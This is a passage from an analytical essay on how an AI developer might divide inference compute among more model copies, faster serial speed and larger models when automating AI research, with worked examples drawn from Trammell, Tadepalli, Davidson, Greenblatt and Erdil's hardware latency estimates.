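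For the budget problem, we can treat this as a ceiling P on the number of useful copies. Copies have their usual exponent λ up to P and an exponent of zero beyond it. With λ = 0.75, φ = 1 and κ = 1.5, copies have a higher return than speed, so a developer with a budget of 1,000 and no ceiling should buy 1,000 copies, which gives an output of 178. If only 100 copies can work usefully at once, the same purchase gives an output of only 32, because the other 900 copies add nothing. The developer should instead buy 100 copies and run them 4.6 times as fast, for an output of 147. Once it reaches the ceiling, the developer should spend the rest of its budget on speed or a larger model, whichever has the higher return.

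Whether speed gets around the ceiling depends on what causes the ceiling. Trammell gives two reasons why AI research isn't perfectly parallel. One is that a million AI researchers have to come up with different plans, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. Faster copies help with this because a small, fast team can do as much thinking as a large, slow one, with fewer researchers to coordinate.

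The other reason is that experiments have what Trammell calls serial depth. Some computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so a developer with more compute can run more experiments side by side but can't shorten any one of them. Faster thinking doesn't shorten them either. Faster chips might, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers it very unlikely that the time for one round of AI self-improvement could get arbitrarily close to zero. If serial depth is the limit, copies again have to wait for experiments to finish, and the return to speed falls as the share of time spent thinking falls.

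Trammell mainly asks whether AI systems that improve AI would set off ever faster progress. The ceiling's effect on the answer depends on how fast it rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs, the ceiling doesn't change the standard forecast. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

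A developer already at the ceiling can use the same growth rates to plan its budget. Suppose inference compute grows tenfold in a year, while better coordination tools triple the number of copies that can work together. The developer should triple its copies, which leaves 3.3 times as much compute for each one, enough to make it about 2.2 times as fast (at κ = 1.5).

Nobody knows where the ceiling is. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has historically improved fast enough that the usual bottleneck was a shortage of researchers. If so, the historical record comes from below the ceiling, so we can't use it to estimate the ceiling's height. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. He adds that the question "has barely been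 studied".

Returns could also fall gradually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a logarithmic version, an idea it credits to Trammell. In this version, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort raises the growth rate of technology from 1.5% a year to about 20%. With a constant λ of 0.75, the same increase would raise research output by a factor of about 180,000.

### Whether AI copies coordinate better than people

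These limits come from experience with people, so they may constrain AI copies less. People need years of training, forget to tell one another things and compete for credit, whereas new AI copies can start with the same weights and context and share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell accepts this, and expects that moving from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But he argues that "a large jump is not the same as an infinite ceiling", so a population of copies that grows fast enough may still reach a limit.

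Some economic theory also supports the objection. *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth* presents a growth model in which promising lines of research are scarce and firms don't coordinate on who pursues which. As a result, some firms duplicate one another's innovations while other innovations go undiscovered. The model is motivated partly by survey evidence that firms rely heavily on secrecy to protect their inventions. A single AI developer has no reason to keep its own copies' work secret from one another, so it could assign each copy a different project and avoid much of this duplication.

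Suppose there are 100 directions worth exploring, and that output is the number of directions covered times the speed of the copies. If 100 copies each pick a direction at random, they cover about 63, and even 300 copies cover only 95. If a coordinator assigns the directions, 100 copies cover all 100. With a budget of 1,000, κ = 1.5 and φ = 1, the best choice without coordination is about 76 copies at 5.6 times the reference speed. With coordination, it is 100 copies at 4.6 times the reference speed, and output is 56% higher. Better coordination therefore favors more copies. But a 101st copy would have no direction left to explore, so coordination raises λ below 100 copies and makes the drop at 100 sharper.

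Coordination doesn't fix the lack of variety among copies of one model. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than 100 copies of Einstein would have. He expects that developers will eventually be able to train AI teams whose members think less alike than those of human teams. Until then, the team in the example effectively has fewer than 100 directions to pursue, because no copy thinks of the rest.

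So the objection is a good reason not to assume that AI teams have the same ceiling as human teams. A mixture of copies and speed still makes sense, because a developer with enough compute still runs out of useful parallel work. I expect better coordination to lead first to a larger team, with speed becoming more attractive later.

### Problems that can't be divided

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that progress on many important problems, including reasoning and planning, requires more serial steps, which have to happen in order, and not just more parallel computation. They compare easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on the others. Many easy puzzles may together take as much computation as one hard puzzle, but more processors speed up only the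 easy ones.

Their definition uses circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates a signal has to pass through in sequence, and its width is roughly the number of gates that work at the same time. A problem is parallel if circuits can solve it with a width that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size and a depth that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of that size. Any other problem is inherently serial.

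The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to compute a circuit's output from its inputs. The natural method is to evaluate the gates in order, since each depends on the results of earlier ones. The problem is P-complete, which means that it is one of the problems computers can solve in a reasonable number of steps, and that a fast parallel method for it would give a fast parallel method for every other such problem. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, and Liu and colleagues state it as an assumption.

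The theory applies quite directly to language models. A standard model has a fixed depth, so it can't solve large serial problems in a single pass. Writing out its reasoning gives it more serial steps, at a rate set by the serial speed s.

Extra copies can replace serial steps, but only in enormous numbers. Suppose a chain has 30 steps, each with two possible results. Instead of working through the chain, each copy could guess a different set of 30 results and check whether they fit together. Covering every possible guess would take 2^30 copies, about a billion, and each further step would double the number.

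This is good evidence that λ is close to zero for some tasks, but it doesn't give a value of λ for research. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the results concern the worst case, and a parallel method may handle most of the cases that come up in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and researchers often use approximations. Much of the serial computation in AI research happens inside experiments, where a faster researcher doesn't help.

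### Research with parallel and serial tasks

Most research projects contain both serial work and work that can be divided among copies. Suppose 10% of a project is serial and the other 90% divides perfectly. With n copies at the reference speed, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/n of the time one copy would need. Even unlimited copies would make it at most ten times faster, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

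The elasticity λ is then the share of the project's remaining time that goes to the divisible work. It is 0.9 with one copy, 0.5 with nine and 0.08 with 100. If φ = 1 and all copies run at the same speed, setting λ = 1/κ gives a best team size of

n = 9 × (κ − 1)

At κ = 2, the best number of copies is nine. With a budget of 1,000, each of the nine can run 10.5 times as fast as the reference, and together they finish the project 53 times as fast as one reference copy. One copy using the whole budget would finish it 32 times as fast, and 1,000 copies at the reference speed would finish it less than ten times as fast.

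A developer can run copies at different speeds, giving parallel tasks to many slow copies and serial tasks to a few fast ones. Suppose that λ is 0.9 for parallel tasks and 0.1 for serial tasks, with φ = 1 and κ = 1.5 for both. The return to speed is then 0.67, which is below λ for parallel tasks and above it for serial tasks. Each kind of task therefore has a corner solution, with all the compute for parallel tasks going to copies and all the compute for serial tasks going to speed.

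The developer still has to divide the budget between the two kinds of task. This division favors a mixture, because the compute used by the two pools adds up and a pool with no compute produces nothing. If total output is the square root of the product of the two outputs, each pool should get compute in proportion to its return, 0.9 to 0.67, or about 57% and 43%. With C = 100, that means 57 copies at the reference speed and one copy at 12 times that speed, for a total output of about 21.6. If every copy had to run at the same speed, the best option would be three copies at about ten times the reference speed, two on parallel tasks and one on serial tasks, for a total output of only 14.1.

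Neither of this lab's pools contains a mixture, but the lab's averages show a moderate number of copies at a moderate speed. Someone who saw only those averages might conclude that the return to each use falls gradually. An estimate of λ based on a lab's total output will therefore depend on which tasks happened to need doing.

The best balance of copies and speed can also change during a project. Nelson's (1959) *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study of weapons development for the US Air Force, examined the advantages of running parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages. This seemed most clearly worthwhile when the project sought a large technical advance. An AI developer could do something similar, with many copies first testing ideas that need little compute and a few fast copies then developing the best one. It can switch more easily than the Air Force could, because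 the same chips can run either many copies or a few fast ones.

In Tadepalli's model, tasks that the AI can't do at all limit how much research a lab can do, and neither more copies nor faster ones can raise that limit. For a lab with 100 human researchers and AI that can do half of the tasks, the limit is equivalent to about 590 researchers.

### How the mixture changes as the budget grows

As the compute budget grows, the extra compute should generally go to either copies or speed, rather than both. It should go to copies, with speed unchanged, when running faster takes increasingly more compute or when copies have to wait for experiments. If there is a limit to how much work can be done in parallel, the best number of copies stays the same and the extra compute goes to speed. A developer may well face both kinds of limit at different budgets.

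This example uses the earlier cost curve with a top speed of 20, λ = 0.5 and φ = 1. It assumes that at most 1,000 copies can work together usefully and that the model stays the same.

| Budget | Copies | Speed | Research output | Gain from 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.79% |
| 19 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.50% |
| 1,900 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 0.50% |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 316 | 0.50% |
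| 190,000 | 1,000 | 18.2 | 575 | 0.09% |

With a very small compute budget, the developer should run one copy and make it faster. From a budget of 19 to one of 19,000, it should hold speed at ten and add copies. Above that, it should increase speed again, even though further speed now takes a lot of compute. The developer's choices in the middle range are therefore a misleading guide to how it should use new compute at smaller or larger budgets.

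When parallel and serial tasks have separate pools of compute, a larger budget goes toward both more copies and more speed. If the budget in that example rises from 100 to 1,000, the parallel pool grows from 57 copies to 574, and the fast copy goes from 12 times the reference speed to 57 times, if any chip can run it that fast. The pools keep the same shares of the budget only because one kind of task can replace the other fairly easily in the example. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, the slower-growing serial output limits total output, so the serial pool should get about 55% of a budget of 100 and about 65% of a budget of 10,000.

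In the last row of the table, a tenfold increase in compute raises research output by only 82%. At that point, 1% more compute adds 0.09% to research output if it goes to speed and nothing if it goes to copies, so a larger model would be a better use of new compute even if its exponent γ were as low as 0.1.

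## How model size enters the choice

A larger model needs more computation for every token, so a fixed budget covers fewer copies of it. It usually has a lower top speed too, since the chips have to read more parameters to produce each token. (Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, loosen the link between capability and cost.)

The benefit of a larger model is harder to quantify. More copies or faster ones produce more work of the same quality, while a larger model may produce better work. Estimates of how much better differ enough to change which of the three options should get the compute.

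### Only trained models are available

A developer can run almost any number of copies and adjust their speed fairly smoothly, but it can choose only among the model sizes it has already trained. Training a model of another size can take an enormous amount of compute.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimate that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data, and running the model takes two. If the developer increases the training data in proportion to the parameters, a model twice as large needs four times the training compute. Parameters then grow as the square root of training compute, so a model with ten times the training compute is about 3.2 times as large and takes about 3.2 times as much compute per token to run.

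Suppose a company has trained models of sizes 1, 4 and 16, but the best size for its research is 8. Training a size-8 model would take 64 times the compute used to train the smallest one, so the company will probably use the size-4 or size-16 model instead.

Training is a fixed cost, though. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, points out that any number of copies can use the same trained parameters. If a company has already trained a large model to sell to customers, its researchers can use it without paying for the training again. But Redwood Research expects that a company wanting several new generations of models within a year would have to shorten its training runs, which favors smaller and faster models, at least as intermediate steps.

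### From training compute to the size exponent

Most estimates of what better models do for research are about training compute, so they need converting before they give a value for γ. Tom Davidson, who has built several models of AI-driven software progress, works with the assumption that ten times the effective training compute makes research go four times as fast. Since the model is then 3.2 times as large,

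γ = ln 4 / ln 3.2 ≈ 1.2

This is above any λ up to 1, so the developer should run the largest model it has. At λ = 0.5, having 3.2 times fewer copies divides research output by 1.8, and the better model multiplies it by 4, for a net gain of about 2.2 times. Even at λ = 1, the net gain is 26%. The return to size is also higher than the return to speed, which is at most 1 when φ = 1 and fast tokens take at least as much compute as slow ones.

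Davidson's cross-check gave a much lower number. He started with a survey of AI lab researchers, done for the forecasting project AI 2027, which implied that a lab of only top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as a lab of only median ones. He combined this with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research of how much effective compute is needed to turn a weaker human-level expert into a better one. Together they imply that ten times the compute speeds up research 2.2 times, which makes γ about 0.68.

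(Davidson first got 1.5 times, because he used a survey figure of 2.5 that compares the all-star lab with a real lab. A real lab already has some top researchers. A better model improves every copy at once, so the comparison with an all-median lab is the right one.)

A tenfold increase in training compute has to multiply research output by 1.8 if λ is 0.5, or by 2.4 if λ is 0.75, to make up for the lost copies. Davidson's assumption gives a gain well above both thresholds. His cross-check gives a gain above only the first, so by that estimate the developer should run more copies of the smaller model if λ is 0.75.

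Davidson took the gap as a sign that he may have given capability too much weight. But the lower number implies that doubling training compute would help less than doubling the number of copies, which he finds hard to believe. At λ = 0.5, for instance, doubling training compute would add 27% to research output and doubling the number of copies would add 41%, even before counting the extra compute needed to run the larger model.

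Both numbers also rely on γ being constant. Davidson asks how many average researchers would match one who is slightly better than average, then assumes that each further step up in ability is worth the same. He accepts that perhaps no number of average people could match a genius, but argues that the method still works if the first step is right and later steps are worth as much. Nobody has data on steps beyond the human range.

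### Better algorithms don't cost copies

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. Only physical compute makes the model larger, so the square-root conversion is wrong for progress from algorithms. A developer who finds a better way to train a model of the same size gets a more capable researcher and can still run as many copies.

Suppose a new generation of models has ten times the effective compute of the last one, with algorithms and chips each contributing a factor of 3.2. The new model is then only 1.8 times as large as the old one. If research goes four times as fast, comparing the two generations gives a γ of 2.4. But the developer could have used the better algorithms at the old size and doubled its research speed without running fewer copies. The larger size contributed only the other doubling, so the right exponent for choosing between the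 two sizes with the new algorithms is still 1.2.

Tadepalli relies mainly on an estimate that algorithmic gains cut the inference compute needed for a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by a factor of 3.2 a year. If that held for research, a developer could match this year's large model next year with one about a third of the size. But the estimate is based on the prices of a small number of open models over a short period. He also uses a much lower estimate, about 9% a year, which counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale.

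### Standard deviations per tenfold compute

In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt measures AI capability in standard deviations of human ability. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, and someone three above ranks about 2,700th. He estimates that ten times the effective compute moves an AI up by roughly one standard deviation.

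Greenblatt's first piece of evidence is how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did on exams with known human scores. GPT-4 did better by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.4 on the verbal GRE and 1.9 on AP calculus. The average gain was 1.2 standard deviations, for what he estimates was 10 to 30 times the effective compute. He also looked at the OpenAI reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each was about one standard deviation better than the one before on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and on AIME, a mathematics competition. OpenAI reported that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt guesses that the increase from o1-preview to o1 was similar.

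This is fairly weak evidence about research ability, because SAT takers are not a sample of AI researchers, contest problems have known answers, and outsiders had to guess much of the compute. Greenblatt himself describes the error bars as huge.

The two comparisons also have different implications for model size. He thinks GPT-3.5 was probably about ten times smaller than GPT-4, not 3.2 times, so gaining that standard deviation may have meant giving up more copies than the square-root rule implies. The reasoning models improved through extra reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at problems and doesn't have to add parameters. Their gains may have required no extra compute per token, although such models often write many more tokens before they answer.

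Other comparisons give higher numbers. Greenblatt gets two to six standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute from the correlation between human brain size and IQ, though he gives this comparison little weight. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, which suggests about four standard deviations per tenfold increase. He thinks the figure might be closer to one if the system couldn't search ahead while playing. AI progress in Go through the human range was also slower than four per tenfold would predict.

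To get γ from any of these, we also need to know what a standard deviation is worth in research. The table uses the square-root rule for size.

| Standard deviations per tenfold compute | γ if each one multiplies research by 1.5 | γ if by 2 | γ if by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 2.41 | 4.82 |

If a tenfold increase in training compute raises ability by one standard deviation, Davidson's assumption implies that each standard deviation quadruples the pace of research, which looks high. Greenblatt suggests that the best few researchers at an AI company may be about three standard deviations above its median employee. If that gap corresponds to the survey's factor of 6.25, each standard deviation multiplies the pace of research by about 1.8, and γ is about 0.53. If parameters also rise tenfold when training compute does, as they may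 have from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, every number in the table halves.

So γ is probably between 0.5 and 1.2 for models near human level, though there is a real chance that it is lower. Within that range, a larger model is at least as good as more copies if λ is 0.5, but either could be better if λ is 0.75.

### Tasks that no number of small copies can do

If γ is constant, enough copies of a weak model can match a strong one, which Tadepalli considers implausible for AI research. He divides research into a continuum of tasks and treats AI progress as affecting capability and efficiency separately. Capability, α, is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the output per unit of inference compute on those tasks. Multiplying efficiency by the available inference compute gives effective compute, X, measured in human researchers. The human staff, L, can do any task.

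The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1. A lab that writes code a thousand times faster but takes just as long to decide which results to believe doesn't make progress a thousand times faster.

Tadepalli's first proposition gives the most research that the lab can do with the best division of labor. If α is below X/(L + X), it is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

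If α is at or above that threshold, R = L + X.

Since the tasks are equally important and hard to substitute for one another, the lab does best to spread each kind of labor evenly over its assigned tasks. Each AI task gets X/α and each human-only task gets L/(1 − α). Below the threshold, each AI task gets more labor than each human-only task, so all the people work on the tasks that AI can't do. The lab would also move some AI labor to those tasks if it could.

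As α, the share of tasks AI can do, rises, the AI labor spreads over more tasks and people concentrate on fewer. At the threshold, every task gets the same amount of labor. Beyond it, people also work on tasks that AI could do, and total output is the sum of human and AI labor. For example, if effective compute provides nine times as much labor as the human staff, the threshold is 90%, and a model that can do 95% of the tasks produces no more research than one that can do 90%.

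### The best size when capability has a cost

Tadepalli's model has no variable for model size, so this extension adds one, m, the AI model's size relative to a reference model. The numbers are invented. The human staff is 1 and effective compute is 100/m, so doubling the AI model's size halves the AI labor. The share of tasks that only humans can do is 0.5 × m^(−0.5), so the reference model can do half of the tasks and a model four times as large can do three quarters. Output is relative to what the staff could produce without AI.

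| Model size | Tasks AI can do | Effective compute | Output, σ = 0.3 | Output, σ = 0.61 | Output, σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 65% | 50 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 75% | 25 | 7.2 | 14.3 | 17.9 |
| 5 | 78% | 20 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 84% | 10 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 89% | 5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, output peaks at about 14 for a model between four and five times the reference size. Output is lower at ten times the reference size because the lab no longer has enough AI labor. At 20 times, the lab is past the threshold, so σ doesn't matter and output is 1 + 5.

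Both elasticities change with model size here. At the reference size, 1% more copies adds only 0.05% to output, while a 1% larger model would add about 1.15% if the number of copies stayed the same. At ten times the reference size, the figures are 0.78% and 0.09%. They are equal, at about 0.48%, near 4.4 times the reference size, which satisfies the condition λ = γ for an interior optimum. Measuring γ at the reference size would have given almost the same value as Davidson's assumption, and a developer who treated it as constant would have chosen far too large a model.

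The best size falls from about 9 when σ is 0.3 to 4.4 when σ is 0.61 and 2.7 when σ is 0.83. When σ is low, tasks are poor substitutes and the ones left to humans hold back everything else, so it is worth running fewer copies of a larger model that can do more of those tasks. Nobody has estimated σ for AI and human research labor. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from *GATE*, which derives it from studies of whole economies, and he tries values from 0 to 0.83.

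In this example, a larger budget should go partly to a larger model and partly to more copies. If inference compute rises tenfold, the best size rises from 4.4 to about 11.7 and the best number of copies from about 23 to about 85, assuming the developer has trained a model that large.

We can check the invented link between size and capability against Tadepalli's calibration. He uses METR's time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with 50% success) and attributes 54% of their growth to training compute, which grew by a factor of 4.5 a year. He also estimates how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Together with the square-root rule, these numbers imply that the human-only share falls as about m^(−1.8), much faster than the m^(−0.5) in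 the example.

With that steeper link, the best size falls to about 2.4 and output rises to about 36, because a modest increase in size removes most of the human-only tasks and the developer can stop there and keep more copies. The exponent is uncertain, since Tadepalli's estimate of how tasks are spread rests on only 15 measured tasks longer than four hours. Reasonable alternatives give exponents from 0.7 to 2.6.

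His calibration also suggests that, over time, AI labor is more likely to be scarce than capability. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient but raises the ceiling set by human-only tasks about 11-fold. Efficiency grows more slowly than the ceiling in 80% of his simulations. If he is right, the case for the largest model weakens as AI improves. However, he designed the simulations to study whether AI progress can keep accelerating by itself, which it does in 49% of them, rather than how to divide a budget.

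This extension of Tadepalli's model probably makes large models look worse than they are. Tadepalli counts doing the same task better as efficiency, so a model with excellent research taste is equivalent to a larger supply of ordinary AI labor on the task of choosing what to study. The example gives larger models no such advantage. If each copy's output on the tasks it can do rose with the square root of its size, effective compute would fall only as 100/√m, the best size would be about 10 instead of 4.4, and output would be about 24.

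### Running two sizes at once

The developer can use different models for different tasks. Suppose it has trained only the reference model and one ten times as large. With σ = 0.61, output is 5.5 if it uses only the smaller model and 10.6 if it uses only the larger one. But it can use the smaller model for the half of the tasks that model can do, and the larger one for the 34% that only the larger one can do. The best division spends 37% of the compute on the smaller model and 63% on the larger one, which raises output to 23.3. The best single size, which this developer hasn't trained, would give 14.3.

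When the question is what share of tasks AI can do, a developer may not need to choose a single model size. A large model should handle the work that needs it, and copies of small models should do the rest. Greenblatt expects something like this in practice, with many copies of weaker, cheaper and faster models running regardless of what else the developer does.

*GATE* leaves out the choice of model size. It assumes that the largest model does every automated task and that the minimum compute needed to run a task depends on the task's difficulty, not the model's size. It acknowledges that a smaller model may sometimes need less compute for simple tasks, but expects the simplification to matter very little. The simplification may be reasonable for forecasting economic growth, but for dividing a research budget it omits the main drawback of larger models, which is that they take more compute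 to run.

### Making a small model work harder

A developer that lacks a large model can try to get equally good results by having a small one reason for longer, search through possible answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far these methods could substitute for a larger model. Their estimates are now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-4 was new at the time and they had too little data to quantify the effect of step-by-step reasoning, which later models use heavily.

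| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Extra inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Sequential reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | about 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Answers that are cheap to check | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |

For a research lab, extra inference compute on a small model is a poor substitute for a larger model that already exists. The small model needs 10 to 100 times the larger model's inference compute to match it on an ordinary language task, so the same budget runs only a tenth to a hundredth as many researchers of the same quality. At λ = 0.5, this divides research output by 3 to 10. Using more inference compute on a small model makes more sense when the company can't afford to train the larger one, or when only a few problems need the extra ability.

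The last row of the table comes mainly from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote solutions to programming contests. More attempts kept helping over a very wide range if automatic tests could check every one. If the system could submit only ten, using 28 times the inference compute could replace a training run only about ten times larger. Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in the larger figure because they had extrapolated well beyond their data. On an easier mathematics benchmark, the gains from extra attempts stopped. Most research ideas are probably closer to the case with ten submissions, because checking them takes an experiment.

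A developer can also use extra training compute to save inference compute, by training a small model on much more data than is usual for its size until it performs as well as a larger one. Using a published scaling law, Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that about 16 times the training compute could cut a model's inference compute to a fifth at the same performance. Companies with many users have a strong reason to do this, so some of a developer's available models may already be more capable than their size suggests.

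A developer with 16 times as much training compute can train a model four times as large, or one that is as good as its current model but a fifth of the size. At λ = 0.5, the smaller model lets the developer run five times as many copies, which raises research output 2.2 times. The larger model, after accounting for the smaller number of copies, raises it 2.6 times on Davidson's assumption but only 1.3 times on his cross-check. At λ = 0.75, the smaller model raises output more under both estimates. A high return to training compute therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the developer should use it to train a larger model.

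*GATE* uses a formula for the trade-off between inference compute and training compute. By default, using 100 times the inference compute on a task substitutes for a training run ten times larger. The maximum is 100,000 times the inference compute, which substitutes for a training run about 316 times larger. These defaults come from Villalobos and Atkinson, so they don't add independent evidence, and *GATE* allows the maximum to be set anywhere from 1,000 to 10 million. If a task needs a larger model than the maximum can substitute for, extra inference compute doesn't help, and the developer has to train a larger model.

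## What serial speed costs on real hardware

Much of the argument so far depends on κ, the speed-cost exponent. To find its actual value, we need to look at what chips do when they produce a token.

### What sets the time per token

One example is Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, running on NVIDIA's H100 chip. Both are old by now, but Erdil gives the numbers for them, and the same steps apply to newer chips.

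Each token takes about 140 billion operations, and an H100 can do about a million billion a second, so a token's arithmetic takes only 0.14 milliseconds.

Reading the parameters takes much longer. A chip has to fetch each parameter from memory before it can calculate with it, and at two bytes each the parameters fill 140 gigabytes. An H100 reads at most 3.3 terabytes a second, so one chip would need 42 milliseconds, about 300 times as long as the arithmetic. (One H100 holds only 80 gigabytes, so in practice the model needs at least two.)

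Spreading the model over more chips shortens both steps, because each chip handles only its share. But the chips then have to exchange partial results. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. In Erdil's model, the chips combine their results four times per layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so each token requires 320 exchanges, and each exchange takes longer if there is more data to send.

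Fixed delays, or latencies, also limit speed, and they don't shrink when there is less data. Erdil assumes about 6.8 microseconds to start an exchange and 4 microseconds to start a calculation, which together add up to about 3.5 milliseconds per token over 320 exchanges. Even if arithmetic, reading and sending data took no time, a model generating one token at a time couldn't produce more than about 290 tokens a second.

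Once a chip has fetched a parameter, it can use that parameter for one copy's token or for 300 copies' tokens, so developers process many requests together in a batch. Reading the parameters takes about as long for a batch of 300 as for a batch of one, so the chip time per token falls almost 300-fold. Beyond that size, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and a larger batch slows every copy without reducing the chip time per token.

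In practice the slowdown starts sooner. Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran 2,993 medical tasks through a 32-billion-parameter model on two older NVIDIA chips. Going from 8 requests at a time to 16 cut total chip time by 40% and slowed each request by 16%. Going from 64 to 128 cut chip time by only another 10% and slowed each request by 44%.

A developer can speed up a copy with smaller batches or with more chips per batch. Either way, each copy uses more chip time.

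### Eight times the chips for four times the speed

The value κ = 1.5 comes from a fact about matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation. Erdil takes it from Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022). Steinhardt wanted to know how fast AI systems could do research and development, which is much the same question a developer faces when dividing a research budget.

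Multiplying two matrices involves three dimensions: the rows of one matrix, the columns of the other, and the dimension they share. Cutting each dimension in half splits the work into eight blocks, one for each of eight chips. Each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but handles a quarter of each matrix, because each matrix has only two of the three dimensions. If data movement limits the speed, the multiplication takes a quarter as long, which halves each chip's utilization, the share of its arithmetic capacity in use.

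One copy therefore needs eight times the chips to think four times as fast. With compute measured in chip time rather than arithmetic operations, κ is 1.5, because 8 = 4^1.5. If φ = 1, the return to speed is 1/1.5, or 2/3, so speed beats copies only if λ is below 2/3.

Applying the same rule five times would give a copy that thinks 1,024 times as fast. According to Erdil, nobody serves models at anything like that speed because latency doesn't shrink when the work is split.

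### The frontier for one model

Erdil's program looks for the highest speed that a given model and chip can reach at each cost per token. It searches over the number of chips, the ways to split the model among them and the batch size. The resulting pairs of speed and cost form a frontier, and a developer who is not on it could run the model faster at the same cost per token.

A simplified version, which counts latency but assumes that sending data takes no time, is easy to work out by hand. With N chips and a batch of about 300, the time per token for Llama 3 70B in milliseconds is

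0.64 × (√N − 1) + 42.4/N

The first term is latency, which grows with √N because the chips split each matrix in both directions, so each exchange involves about √N of them. The second is the time to read the parameters, which are divided among the chips. Past 26 chips, adding more increases latency by more than it reduces reading time, so the copy slows down.

The batch size is fixed, so compute per copy rises in proportion to N. κ is then the percentage increase in N that makes a copy one percent faster. The values in the table come from the formula.

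| Chips | Tokens a second | Cost per token, relative to the minimum | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 89 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 154 | 1.22 | 1.47 |
| 12 | 196 | 1.45 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 219 | 1.72 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 230 | 2.05 | 6.3 |
| 26 | 235 | 2.6 | no limit |

Running a copy faster adds almost nothing to the cost of a token up to about 90 tokens a second. At around 150 tokens a second, κ is near 1.5. Above 200, latency severely limits further gains, and a 7% increase in speed, from 219 to 235 tokens a second, takes 63% more chips.

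When κ rises with speed, the best speed is the one where κ = φ/λ, as worked out earlier. With φ = 1, that is 136 tokens a second if λ is 0.75, 192 if λ is 0.5 and 219 if λ is 0.3. These speeds are fairly close together, so a developer who chooses the best speed for λ = 0.75 when λ is really 0.5 loses only about 7% of its research output.

The simplified version understates the cost of high speeds, though. It implies that a copy at top speed costs less than three times the minimum per token, which Erdil calls unrealistic. In practice, sending data takes time, and a larger batch has more data to send, so fast copies need smaller batches.

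### What the full model predicts

Erdil's full model includes the time to send data and uses more detailed latencies. The table gives its results for five models on H100s at $2 per chip-hour, all using speculative decoding (explained below). The "market" columns are his estimate of where companies would choose to serve each model, and the last two columns ignore cost.

| Model | Market speed (tokens a second) | Cost per million tokens | Chips per copy | Top speed | Chips at top speed |
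|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 128 | $0.54 | 0.12 | 199 | 125 |
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 0.05 | 189 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 0.14 | 122 | 48 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | $4.53 | 0.47 | 106 | 460 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 0.22 | 215 | 14 |

The architecture for GPT-4 is an outside estimate, since OpenAI never published it.

Here, the compute needed per copy rises much more steeply with speed. At 107 tokens a second, seven chips serve a batch of 136 copies of Llama 3 70B, so each copy uses about a twentieth of a chip. At top speed, a single copy uses 24 chips, which is about 470 times the compute for less than twice the speed.

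To find the market speeds, Erdil assumed that the value of a token rises with a power of its speed. A power of about 3 fitted the services available in 2024, although his table uses 4. On a smooth frontier, κ at the chosen speed is one more than that power, so it is 4 or 5. A research lab with φ = 1 should run its copies that fast only if λ is 0.25 or lower. If λ is 0.5, it should run them more slowly than the model's commercial customers would want.

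### Larger models reach the wall sooner

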